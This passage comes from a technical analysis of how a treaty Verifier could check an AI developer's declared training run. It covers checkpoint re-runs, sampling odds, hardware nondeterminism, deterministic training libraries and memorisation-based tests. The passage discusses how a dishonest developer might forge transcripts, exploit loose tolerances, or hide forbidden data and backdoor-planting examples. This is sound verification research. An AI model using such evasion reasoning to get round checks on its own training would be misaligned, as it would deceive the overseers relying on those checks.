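
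1. It loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W_{i−1}.
2. It obtains the declared batches and compares their hashes with the record.
3. It runs the k declared updates, which gives the weights Ŵ_i.
4. It measures the distance between Ŵ_i and the Prover's next checkpoint, W_i, and rejects the transcript if the distance is above a set tolerance.

A checkpoint has to contain both the weights and the optimiser state, which is the running averages of earlier gradients that most update rules use. Without these averages, the re-run would compute the wrong weights at the first step.

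Each segment must also start from exactly the weights in which the previous one ended, and the last must end in the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their version of the check does not yet require this, so a Prover could submit genuine segments from one run and the finished model from another. Comparing hashes would prevent this.

The raw distance in the fourth step is hard to interpret, because it depends on the number of weights and the length of the segment. Choi and colleagues therefore divide it by the distance that the weights moved:

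e_i = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖) / 2]

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, and the denominator is the average of the movement in the re-run and the movement in the transcript. In the one-weight model, the true weight went from 1 to 1.4, while re-running with the falsely declared example x = 1, y = 2 gave 1.2. The mismatch is 0.2 and the average movement is 0.3, so the error is 0.67. The error is at most 2, which it reaches if the Prover skipped the segment and submitted the old checkpoint again.

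Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if

Pr[e_i < ε] > 1 − δ

where the probability is over the random noise of the hardware. The value of ε sets the largest mismatch that passes, and δ limits how often noise may push an honest segment over that mark. A Verifier who lowers ε to catch more forgeries has to accept a higher δ, which means more false alarms.

### How many segments to re-run

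Re-running every segment would take as much computation as the training itself, so the Verifier has to choose which ones to re-run. Jia and colleagues proposed re-running the segments with the largest weight changes in each epoch (one full pass through the dataset). They reasoned that honest updates tend to be small and that a forger's errors would be easiest to see in the large ones. Later published work defeated this rule. Jia and colleagues had also noted that a Verifier who picks enough segments at random can be confident of the result. Random selection also lets the Verifier calculate that confidence.

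If a fraction q of the segments is false and the Verifier re-runs n of them at random, the probability of drawing at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share of segments that are false | Re-runs for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the total number of segments, so the check takes less computation if the segments are short. The assumed frontier run lasts 90 days on 64,000 chips. With a checkpoint every hour, 22 segments are about 1% of the run, and a Verifier with 1,000 chips of the same kind would need 59 days to repeat them. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, it would need about ten days to repeat 22 segments.

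But the Prover would then have to store nearly 13,000 checkpoints. If each weight takes up ten bytes together with its optimiser state, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 130 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage by having the Prover commit to a hash of the checkpoints after every epoch. A random draw then determines which segments the Prover must keep, and it may delete the rest. In their experiments, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. (A language model that sees its data only once would need a different interval, such as a day.)

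The Prover must not know in advance which segments the Verifier will pick, or it could train those honestly and invent the others. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the random numbers from a source that does not exist until the Prover has committed, such as the next block of a public blockchain. They also point out that if the Verifier draws a fixed number of segments epoch by epoch, the Prover can safely fabricate the rest of the run once the last draw has appeared. Drawing each segment independently with the same small probability would avoid this.

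Their experiments roughly agree with the formula. They trained three kinds of small network, with at most 500,000 weights, and fabricated part of each run by submitting a frozen checkpoint for every skipped step. With ten re-runs, the formula predicts that 35% of runs with 10% of their steps fabricated will pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the network. With 30% of the steps fabricated, it predicts that 3% will pass, and 2% to 4% did. No run with half its steps fabricated passed.

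The value of q depends on how the Prover arranges its lie. Under the proposed 5% limit on computer code, a Prover that used 10% must disguise at least 5% of the data. Even if it packs the disguised data into as few segments as possible, about 5% of the segments are false, and the Verifier needs 45 re-runs for a 90% chance of finding a false segment. If the Prover instead spreads the lie evenly, every segment is slightly false, and a single re-run could expose it if the tolerance is tight enough.

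Sampling works badly when the forbidden data fit into one segment, as a few hundred poisoned examples easily would. If only one of a run's 13,000 segments is false, 22 re-runs have a 0.17% chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues accept this limit. They use re-running to determine whether suspicious segments are false, after checks that need less computation and cover the whole run, such as tests of whether the model has memorised the declared data.

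A larger sample also raises the risk of false alarms for honest Provers. If noise pushes an honest segment over the tolerance 1% of the time, an honest Prover has a 20% chance of failing at least one of 22 re-runs, and a 90% chance of failing at least one of 230. To keep the risk at 1% over 230 re-runs, the false alarm rate per segment, δ, would have to be about 0.00004. The Verifier could repeat a failed segment to check whether the mismatch was chance, but this would not help if its chips differ systematically from the Prover's.

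### Why an honest re-run does not match exactly

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

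Training consists largely of such sums. A chip divides each one among thousands of small processors that work at the same time, and some programs add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Many programs also run brief speed tests to choose the fastest of several ways to perform an operation, so the order can change from one run to the next. The order also changes when the Prover and the Verifier divide the model among different numbers of chips. Some types of chip round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Different chips can also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

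Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this reproduction error. They trained four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights on tables, images and film reviews. They loaded each checkpoint, repeated the training step that followed it, and measured the distance from the result to the next checkpoint. They did this ten times and recorded the largest distance.

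With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the error was at most about 10⁻⁶. Changing the batch size changed the error by at most a factor of ten, and larger models did not have larger errors. The number format had a larger effect. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, and switching a small image model with 62,000 weights from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 raised the error from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The largest error in bfloat16 was 6 × 10⁻⁴, in the model with 5.7 million weights.

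The type of chip also made a difference. Suliman and colleagues repeated the training of the small image model on two Nvidia graphics cards, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100, with and without the setting that forces a fixed order of operations:

| Setting | Re-run on the same type of card | Re-run on the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

The deterministic setting removed the error on identical hardware and software, but it increased the error between the two cards because each card has its own fixed order.

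These figures do not directly give a tolerance for a frontier model, because they are distances after one step in tiny models, and a segment may contain hundreds of steps. Developers are also moving to number formats with fewer digits. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that running a language model with eight billion weights on four chips instead of two was enough to change some of its predictions. With 4-bit numbers, 18 times as many predictions changed as with bfloat16.

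### Choosing the tolerance

Suliman and colleagues describe how a careful Verifier could reject an honest Prover. In their example, the Verifier measures a reproduction error of 10⁻⁸ on its own RTX 4090 and sets that as the limit. The Prover trained on a V100, so its true transcript shows an error of up to 10⁻⁶ and fails. If the Verifier raises the limit to 10⁻⁶ to accept the honest transcript, any forgery with an error below 10⁻⁶ will also pass.

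How much this helps a forger depends on how closely they can imitate the true update. In most settings Suliman and colleagues tried, known ways of forging data left errors far above the noise. The margin was smallest in bfloat16, which matters because large developers widely use 16-bit formats.

In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error that the Verifier saw when it repeated segments of its own training run. For the image network, this gave limits of 5% to 84% of the distance that the weights moved in a segment. The check rejected 3% of honest runs of this network. It also accepted a segment in which the Prover had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, because the error was 0.58 and the limit for that run was 0.65. A limit this loose hardly constrains the data. Jia and colleagues had suggested an equally loose rule of thumb, the average size of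 a few training updates.

Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues take the opposite position and would accept no error at all, arguing that any difference must be a sign of cheating if the Verifier has the original seeds, software and hardware. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general rule, because the original hardware is often not available. It seems more realistic for a treaty, because the parties could require deterministic settings in advance and the Verifier could keep a few chips of every type that the Prover uses for training. This would not be enough for a large run, however, because the order in which numbers are added also depends on the number of chips, and the Verifier will have far fewer than the Prover.

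Another option is to set a small tolerance for each type of operation instead of one large tolerance for a whole segment. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that does this by combining theoretical bounds on rounding with measured errors, and it traces any dispute to a single operation. The smaller tolerances leave a forger less room, and the Prover can keep using its usual fast software.

### Removing the noise

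The dilemma disappears if the re-run gives exactly the same bits, because the Verifier can then compare hashes and reject a segment if even one digit differs.

Some developers already train deterministically, mainly to find bugs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic software for the whole of training, with what it calls minimal overhead. Estimates of the overhead vary. Rhyner and colleagues cite 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a figure of about 20% for how much fixing the order of operations slows matrix multiplication, and *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic mode can lower training throughput by up to 37.9%. *DASH* also describes a schedule that makes one of the slowest deterministic operations up to 1.28 times as fast. The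 overhead is therefore probably acceptable for a Prover on its own machines. Getting the same bits on the Verifier's machines is harder, and researchers have tried several methods.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses rounding to remove the small differences between results from different chips. The Prover computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. Because the chips' results usually differ only in the last few digits, they nearly always round to the same number. Occasionally, though, a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other down, and the two runs then diverge. The Prover therefore logs its rounding direction for values near a midpoint, and the Verifier copies it where necessary. With this log, the method produced identical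 models on three types of Nvidia chip.

The log is large: for a small language model, it took about 20 megabytes per training step of 512 tokens, although the Verifier needed only about 20 of the logged decisions in each step. At that rate, training a model of only 117 million weights on 400 billion tokens would require a log of about 16 petabytes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adds that the disagreement is not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

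Arun and colleagues instead rewrote the operations. Their library, RepOps, uses one fixed order on every chip for additions whose order affects the result, and runs only other steps in parallel. In a matrix multiplication, for instance, the chip can compute the entries of the result in any order, but it has to add up the terms of each entry one after another. This version worked only for programs that run on a single chip.

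The same company, Gensyn, has extended the method to a cluster. For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about four weeks and published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. The order of the data and of the sums does not depend on the type of machine, so anyone can replay a step on a single graphics card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. The run stopped several times and restarted from earlier checkpoints, which repeated some steps, and Donaghy and colleagues confirmed that the hashes for those steps matched.

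CertiSum, by Rhyner and colleagues, relies on the low precision of 4-bit numbers. The product of two such numbers has so few digits that a chip can usually add up thousands of them in a 32-bit register without rounding. If nothing is rounded, the order of the additions does not affect the result. CertiSum checks whether each result avoided rounding and recomputes the others exactly. On educational web text, 99.2% of the results fit in the register. Over 200 training steps, an Nvidia and an AMD chip produced identical weights, as did groups of one, two and four AMD chips. With the manufacturers' standard software, the loss on the Nvidia and AMD chips typically differed by about 1%, and at worst by 20%.

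| Method | Largest model tested | Hardware that gave identical results | Training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights, fine-tuning | Three types of Nvidia chip | 1.2–1.4 times for the Prover, 1.3–1.7 times for the Verifier |
| RepOps on one chip (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | Single Nvidia chips of different types | 1.7–4.7 times for a model of 1 billion weights, 2.3 times for 8 billion |
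| RepOps on a cluster (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion, complete pretraining | Nvidia and Apple chips, ordinary processors, any number of chips | 5.2–6.8 times |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | 8 billion for 200 steps; speed tests up to 14 billion | Nvidia and AMD chips, groups of up to four | 1.1–1.8 times |

The rows use different baselines. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training, which is already slow, whereas Donaghy and colleagues compared it with well-optimised 16-bit training and themselves trained in 8-bit numbers to save time. In 16 bits, their reproducible software took 12 times as long as the usual kind on a single server.

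No developer would accept a fivefold slowdown for a frontier model, and a rule requiring one would in effect limit training. An overhead of 10% to 80% is high but negotiable. However, the method that achieves it has run for only 200 steps on at most four chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips.

### Settling a dispute

If a re-run fails, the Prover can claim that the Verifier made the mistake. A regulator might overrule that claim, but rival states need evidence that a third party can check without repeating months of training.

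Srivastava and colleagues call their approach "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the training, and both sides store the hashes of their checkpoints in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. If the top hashes differ, they compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 80,000 checkpoints, this takes 17 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the short stretch of training just before that checkpoint.

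Verde narrows the dispute further. The client gives the same job to two or more trainers and, if their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they diverge. The trainers split this step into individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and submit hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs differ, and computes it itself. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

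The trainers can avoid saving every step by keeping 20 checkpoints, repeating only the disputed twentieth of the run with finer checkpoints, and continuing until they reach a single step. The extra work totals 1/20 + 1/400 + …, or less than 6% of the original training. A Prover that cannot store 13,000 checkpoints could use the same method if its training is exactly reproducible. It would keep a few checkpoints and many hashes, and rebuild any other checkpoint when the Verifier asks for it.

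Verde guarantees the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest. That assumption suits a customer who hires competing cloud companies. In arms control, the natural second trainer is the Verifier, using a cluster that both sides trust. Repeating the whole run there would double the computation, but the Verifier could instead apply Verde only to the sampled segments. This would let it prove any lies it found, though it would not help it find more.

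### Whether sampling is enough when much is at stake

Arun and colleagues regard proof-of-learning and the tests of Choi and colleagues as heuristics without rigorous guarantees. They write that, given the published attacks, such methods are "perhaps only applicable to low-value tasks". This is a serious objection to using them in a treaty, where the gain from cheating may be enormous. The only alternative they consider that has full guarantees is a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the program correctly, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training.

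Part of the objection applies to features that a Verifier can change. Arun and colleagues describe proof-of-learning with its original rule of checking the largest updates. If the Verifier instead picks segments at random after the Prover has committed, the probabilities in the table above hold however clever the forger is, provided that a false segment fails when the Verifier re-runs it. A loose tolerance can let false segments pass, as the half-computed segment in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues showed. An exact comparison of hashes catches every segment whose declared data lead to different weights. Random selection and exact re-runs together seem strong enough to deter a Prover that fears exposure from lying about several per cent of the data.

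Both schemes can miss a lie that fits into a few steps. Donaghy and colleagues raise this objection because a handful of data points can be enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They propose repeating the whole run, with many volunteers each checking a few of the 80,957 steps. One step takes a single H100 about 20 minutes, and the whole run would take it nearly four years. Sharing the work is feasible for a public model with 1.6 billion weights, but for a secret frontier model the Verifier would have to repeat the whole run itself, at the full cost of training.

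Donaghy and colleagues also write that the final hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained exactly as declared. An exact replay of every step proves faithfulness but not uniqueness, because the false example x = 2, y = 3 in the one-weight model would also pass.

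## Testing whether recent data are memorised

The Verifier can apply the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues to every segment. A neural network predicts its training data slightly better than other data of the same kind, and Choi and colleagues found that this advantage is largest for the data it has just trained on and then fades. The Verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data that the Prover declared was used immediately before it.

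### The memorisation score

The Verifier needs some comparison data on which the model has not trained. The Prover therefore holds back a random part of its dataset, the validation set. For a data point d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = (average loss of W on the validation set) − (loss of W on d)

Suppose a language model has an average loss of 3.20 on unseen text and a loss of 3.05 on a news article that the Prover declared. The article's score is 0.15. By itself this proves little, because the article may simply be easy to predict. The Verifier therefore also computes the score at the previous checkpoint and takes the difference:

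Δ(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_{i−1})

If the losses at the previous checkpoint were 3.24 on unseen text and 3.18 on the article, the score there was 0.06, and it has since jumped by 0.09. An easy article is easy at both checkpoints, so most of that advantage cancels out. So does the model's general improvement, because the loss on unseen text falls with it. The remaining difference is the effect of training on the article between the two checkpoints, plus noise. The noise is large for any single article, so the Verifier has to test many.

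### A ceiling on skipped data

A Prover may declare more data than it used. For example, it could skip half of a segment's declared data and train on forbidden data instead, so that the number of training steps still looks right. Choi and colleagues use the jumps in memorisation to put an upper bound on how much data the Prover could have skipped.

The Verifier computes the jumps of the unseen data and finds the value that 10% of them fall below. It then computes the fraction of the segment's declared points whose jumps fall below the same value, which Choi and colleagues call the fraction below quantile (FBQ). The cut-off p need not be 10%, but it should be well below one half. If the model did train on the declared points, very few of them should have such low jumps. Points that the Prover skipped should behave like unseen data, so about 10% of them will fall below the value.

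If the Prover skipped a fraction κ of the segment, the declared data are a mixture of the two kinds:

FBQ(declared) = (1 − κ) · FBQ(trained) + κ · FBQ(unseen) ≥ κ · FBQ(unseen)

Dividing by FBQ(unseen) gives the ratio

λ = FBQ(declared) / FBQ(unseen) ≥ κ

so the skipped fraction cannot be larger than λ. (In the published formula for FBQ, one inequality sign is the wrong way round and would select the highest jumps. The explanation around it makes clear that the lowest are meant.)

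Suppose the Verifier samples 1,000 declared points, and 1% of trained points and 10% of skipped points fall below the cut-off. If the Prover is honest, 10 points fall below it, so λ = 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. If the Prover skipped half of the segment, the 500 trained points contribute 5 and the 500 skipped points contribute 50, so λ = 0.055/0.10 = 0.55.

The honest Prover in this example skipped nothing and still has a λ of 0.1, because λ is only an upper bound on how much was skipped. A low λ rules out a large omission, but even an honest Prover can have a high λ. If training left no trace, λ would be close to 1 for every Prover. Choi and colleagues therefore use a high λ only as a reason to re-run the segment.

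The ceiling also depends on the assumption that skipped points behave like unseen ones. This is reasonable for most data, since the validation set is a random part of the same dataset. The assumption fails if the Prover skipped a text but trained on a close copy of it, because training on the copy would also lower the loss on the skipped text.

### Testing the declared order

Another test checks whether the model trained on the data in the declared order. The Verifier compares the segment's data with random training data from the whole run, because a Prover that lied only about the order would still have trained on all the data.

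The Verifier finds the median jump of the random training data at checkpoint W_i and counts how many of the segment's declared points have a larger jump. If the declared segment has no special connection with this checkpoint, each point has a 50% chance of being above the median. The count then follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value is the probability of getting at least this many points above the median by chance. For example, if 65 of 100 points are above it, the p-value is about 0.002.

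The Verifier can also pool the segments. With 55 of 100 points above the median, a single segment has a p-value of 0.18, which is weak evidence. If 18 segments each have 55 of 100, the total is 990 of 1,800, and the p-value is about 0.00001. Pooling lets the Verifier use a small sample from each segment, but it supports only a claim about the run as a whole. It could miss a few false segments among many true ones, so the protocol also tests each segment separately.

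A low p-value in this test favours the Prover. If a segment gives a high p-value, Choi and colleagues propose that the Verifier repeat the test with a larger sample. If the segment fails again, the Verifier would re-run it or reject the transcript. The test can assign a data point to a segment, but not to a step within it. A Prover that goes through its dataset several times must therefore save at least two checkpoints in each pass. Otherwise, every segment would contain the same data.

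### GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on a public collection of web pages. The run took 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens, just under one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and computed the average score of each segment's data at each checkpoint.

For a true transcript, the score of a segment's data should peak at the checkpoint saved directly after that segment. On average it did, then declined gradually. Choi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different random order and confirmed that the pattern depended on the order of the data. The pattern also appeared in a run that went through the data twice. Most points in a segment had jumps above the median, so the effect did not come from a few outliers, and a small sample was enough to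 detect it. The effect was weakest in the first segment, when the learning rate was still rising from its low starting value.

Choi and colleagues also tested three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI has published 144 checkpoints for each model, along with the exact order of the training data. Choi and colleagues examined blocks of about 19 checkpoints from the middle of training for all three models, and also from near the end for the smallest and largest. They sampled 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the data.

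The effect was clearer in the larger models. In the model with 1 billion weights, it was visible even in a 0.1% sample and remained clear at the last few checkpoints. In the model with 70 million weights, it weakened as training went on, and near the end the jumps of recent and unseen data had almost the same distribution. Choi and colleagues connect this with the falling learning rate, since smaller updates have smaller effects. In this small model, λ was also too high to be useful, even when the Prover had skipped nothing. In the other models, λ stayed low for honest segments, and in the largest it was still only about 0.05 when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart.

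The sampling rate determines how much computation the Verifier needs. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same data, and Choi and colleagues calculate that their tests with a 1% sample take 1.3% as much computation as the training. For the frontier run assumed earlier, which used 64,000 chips for 90 days, a Verifier with 1,000 chips would need 77 days. But the precision of the tests depends on the number of sampled points, not on their share of the data. If that run used ten trillion tokens, each hour of training would contain about 1.1 million sequences of 4,096 tokens. A 0.1% sample would still include more than a thousand sequences from each hour, and the 1,000 chips could test every hour of the run in about eight days.

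### Whether the effect holds at larger scale

No one appears to have published a repetition of these tests on a model with more than a billion weights. Choi and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and ask for experiments with other kinds of models and data. Later research on how language models forget gives some idea of what to expect.

The most useful evidence comes from Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They trained models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights and measured each finished model's loss on its training batches, in the order it had seen them. The loss on the earliest batches was about as high as on unseen data. It was lower on later batches, and in some runs it rose again on the last ones.

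The depth of this dip depended more on the number of training tokens per weight than on the size of the model. Models with 111 million and 3.3 billion weights had dips of similar depth when both trained on 20 tokens per weight, and the dip became shallower with more tokens per weight. This may explain why Choi and colleagues found a stronger effect in the larger Pythia models. All Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the smallest of the three had roughly 4,300 tokens per weight and the largest roughly 300.

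If the effect depends on the number of tokens per weight, a frontier model with a trillion weights trained on ten trillion tokens should show it clearly, because it has only ten tokens per weight. A model with ten billion weights trained on the same data would have 1,000, so the Verifier would need larger samples. Bergsma and colleagues also tested small mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as many large models now do. These had deeper dips than ordinary models trained on the same data. This is encouraging for the tests, although a dip in the finished model's loss is not quite the same as a jump between two checkpoints.

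Memorisation tests are less reliable for the end of training, whatever the scale. Many developers lower the learning rate to zero, so the last batches barely change the model. Bergsma and colleagues use this to explain a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta trained the largest one on mathematics exercises during the last 40 million tokens, or about three steps, while the learning rate fell to zero, and found no improvement on similar exercises. A Verifier should therefore always re-run the last segments, because a memorisation test may fail an honest Prover there.

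More frequent checkpoints also give a stronger signal, but the Prover has to store them. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted nine extra batches into the training of a model with 1.5 billion weights, and compared its loss on them with that of a nearly identical model that never trained on them. The loss fell sharply after each batch and reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, probably because the update rule carries part of each gradient into the following steps. It then rose gradually to the level of the other model. By the end of a long segment, the model has therefore already begun to forget the data from the start of the segment.

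Some texts do not fade in this way. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied sequences that Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights can reproduce word for word. They found that larger models forget less. Sequences that occur many times in the data need the repetition because training on other data keeps overwriting them, whereas the rare sequences that a model memorises are hardly affected by other data. The Verifier should remove duplicates from its sample, because repeated texts leave traces in several segments.

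### Traces of the whole training order

The strongest evidence that models retain the order of their data comes from research on how a developer can prove that someone else's model derives from its own. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the fact that later training data weaken the traces of earlier data without quite erasing them. They name this effect after the palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing still shows faintly beneath the newer text.

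The test takes a random sample of the developer's training sequences and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. It then computes the rank correlation between these probabilities and the sequences' positions in the training order. If the developer shuffled its data and the suspect model is independent of this training run, any correlation is due to chance. The distribution of these correlations is known, so the test gives an exact p-value.

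Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce it by subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same text. The test then needs only about a tenth as many queries. The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. With a million sequences, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero.

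Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to models with 1 to 12 billion weights from two series with public training data, Pythia and OLMo. EleutherAI trained two versions of each Pythia model, one on a dataset called the Pile and one on the Pile without duplicates, and each version has its own data order. The table gives p-values for samples of 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens.

| Model, as labelled | Tested against the order of the full Pile | Tested against the order of the Pile without duplicates |
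|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.95 |
| Pythia 1.4B, without duplicates | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| Pythia 2.8B, without duplicates | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B, without duplicates | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

The results in the fifth row are reversed. According to its documentation, this model trained on the data without duplicates, but it almost certainly trained on the full Pile. Many researchers use this model to study how training works. The mistake was presumably innocent, but a Verifier would want to find false declarations of this kind, and the test found this one without re-running any training.

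Traces of the training order last a long time. In one Pythia comparison, a test of the order of the first 70,000 steps still gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ after another 70,000 steps of training. For an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, a test of the order of the first pass through the data still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested more than 40 models that other people had trained further, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

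This is compatible with what Bordt and Pawelczyk found, which was that their model soon did no better on an inserted batch than if it had never trained on it. They looked at single batches, and a remaining effect too small to detect in one batch can become detectable across 100,000 sequences from the whole run.

Such traces may appear in a model's activations, the values it computes internally as it processes a text, as well as in its loss. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. The average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell facts in the first set from facts in the last with about 90% accuracy, and with about 63% accuracy after the model had trained further on all six sets mixed together. However, training on an old set again moved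 its average activations to the recent end of the line, so a Prover could change the apparent date of its data.

The palimpsest test is useful to a Verifier because it needs only the final weights and the declared order, so a Prover cannot pass it by inventing intermediate checkpoints. But the test can barely detect partial lies. If a tenth of the declared sequences were invented and spread evenly over the run, the correlation would fall by about a tenth, and a p-value like the 10⁻¹⁴² that Kuditipudi and colleagues report for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights would rise only to about 10⁻¹¹⁵. The test can show that a declared history is related to the model, but λ is better suited to finding gaps in that history.

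### Can a membership test prove anything?

A membership test infers from a model's behaviour whether it trained on certain data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such tests cannot serve as proof. They consider lawsuits in which authors or publishers accuse an AI company of training on their work. To convince a judge, the accuser must show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it would rarely flag a model that did not train on the work. Measuring this rate would require training many models in the same way but without the work, and an outsider has neither the data nor the money to do this.

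Researchers have tried to avoid this by comparing the work with other texts that the model cannot have trained on. Zhang and colleagues object that these texts always differ from the work in some way. News articles published after the training data ends, for example, cover different events. Even a perfectly matched alternative may not help. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that trained on Wikipedia but not on her books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because Wikipedia discusses the books.

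They accept the test if someone draws the text at random from a known set before training, and nothing else in the training data depends on the draw. For example, a newspaper could hide a string drawn at random from 1,000 possibilities in its web pages. If a model did not train on these pages, the chance that the true string is among the ten strings to which it assigns the highest probability is at most 1%. This holds however badly or strangely the model was trained, because only ten of the 1,000 strings can be in its top ten.

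A random data order works in the same way, except that a text's position in training is random rather than its content. If the order is random and the model's training was independent of it, the declared data for a segment are a random sample of the dataset. Each text then has a one-half chance of lying above the median, whatever the data are about and however the Prover trained the model, so the Verifier need not train any comparison models. This answers Zhang and colleagues' objection for the order test of Choi and colleagues and for the palimpsest test, as long as the order really was random.

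That condition is serious when the Prover supplies the order, because a dishonest Prover can take texts that the model never trained on, measure their jumps at each checkpoint, and assign each text to the segment where its jump is largest. The declared data would then pass the test. This is not a concern in the setting of Kuditipudi and colleagues, where the party that runs the test shuffled the data itself. Choi and colleagues prevent this attack by computing the order from the dataset, so the Prover cannot choose the order afterwards.

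The random order also doesn't remove the problem of related texts. A Prover could declare one set of documents and train on altered versions of them in the declared order. The model's loss on the declared versions would still fall at the right moments, just as training on Wikipedia makes the text of Harry Potter more probable. A low p-value therefore means that the Prover trained on the declared data or on something closely related.

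The ratio λ has no exact false-positive rate, because it depends on how skipped data behave. But unlike the accuser in a lawsuit, the Verifier has the checkpoints, the data and the settings. It can load the checkpoint before a segment, train from there on other data from the same dataset, and measure how the declared data score on the resulting model. This shows directly what the test would give if the Prover had skipped the segment. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests in such cases, where the tester controls the training. Each trial takes as much computation as re-running a segment, so the Verifier could run a few to calibrate λ, but not one for every segment.

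Errors also have different consequences than in a lawsuit, where a false positive means that an innocent company is accused. Here the Prover wants a positive result, so a false positive means that the Verifier believes a dishonest Prover. A false negative hurts an honest Prover, but re-running the segment can clear it. False negatives are most likely for small models and near the end of training.

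### Data that the Prover did not declare

A Prover that passes these tests has probably trained on the declared data, or on close variants of them, at about the declared time. The tests do not rule out undeclared data, because the Verifier can compute scores only for texts it has, and the declared data would be memorised as usual whether or not the Prover also trained on other data.

The Verifier could guess what the Prover might be hiding, such as a public collection of exploit code, and compute scores for it. But then Zhang and colleagues' objection applies in full. Nobody assigned the exploit code to random positions in the run, so the Verifier cannot know what scores to expect from a model that did not train on it. The code may score well simply because the model trained on a lot of other code.

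The publishers of such collections could help by hiding random strings in them in advance. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested inserted strings and found that sequences of rare tokens left the strongest traces, and that repeating such a string 16 times doubled the measured effect. Hidden strings would give the Verifier a sound test for undeclared data, but only if the data's publisher takes part and the Prover does not find and remove the strings. For forbidden data that the Prover collected privately or wrote itself, the Verifier still has to rely on re-running.

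## Fixing the starting weights and data order in advance

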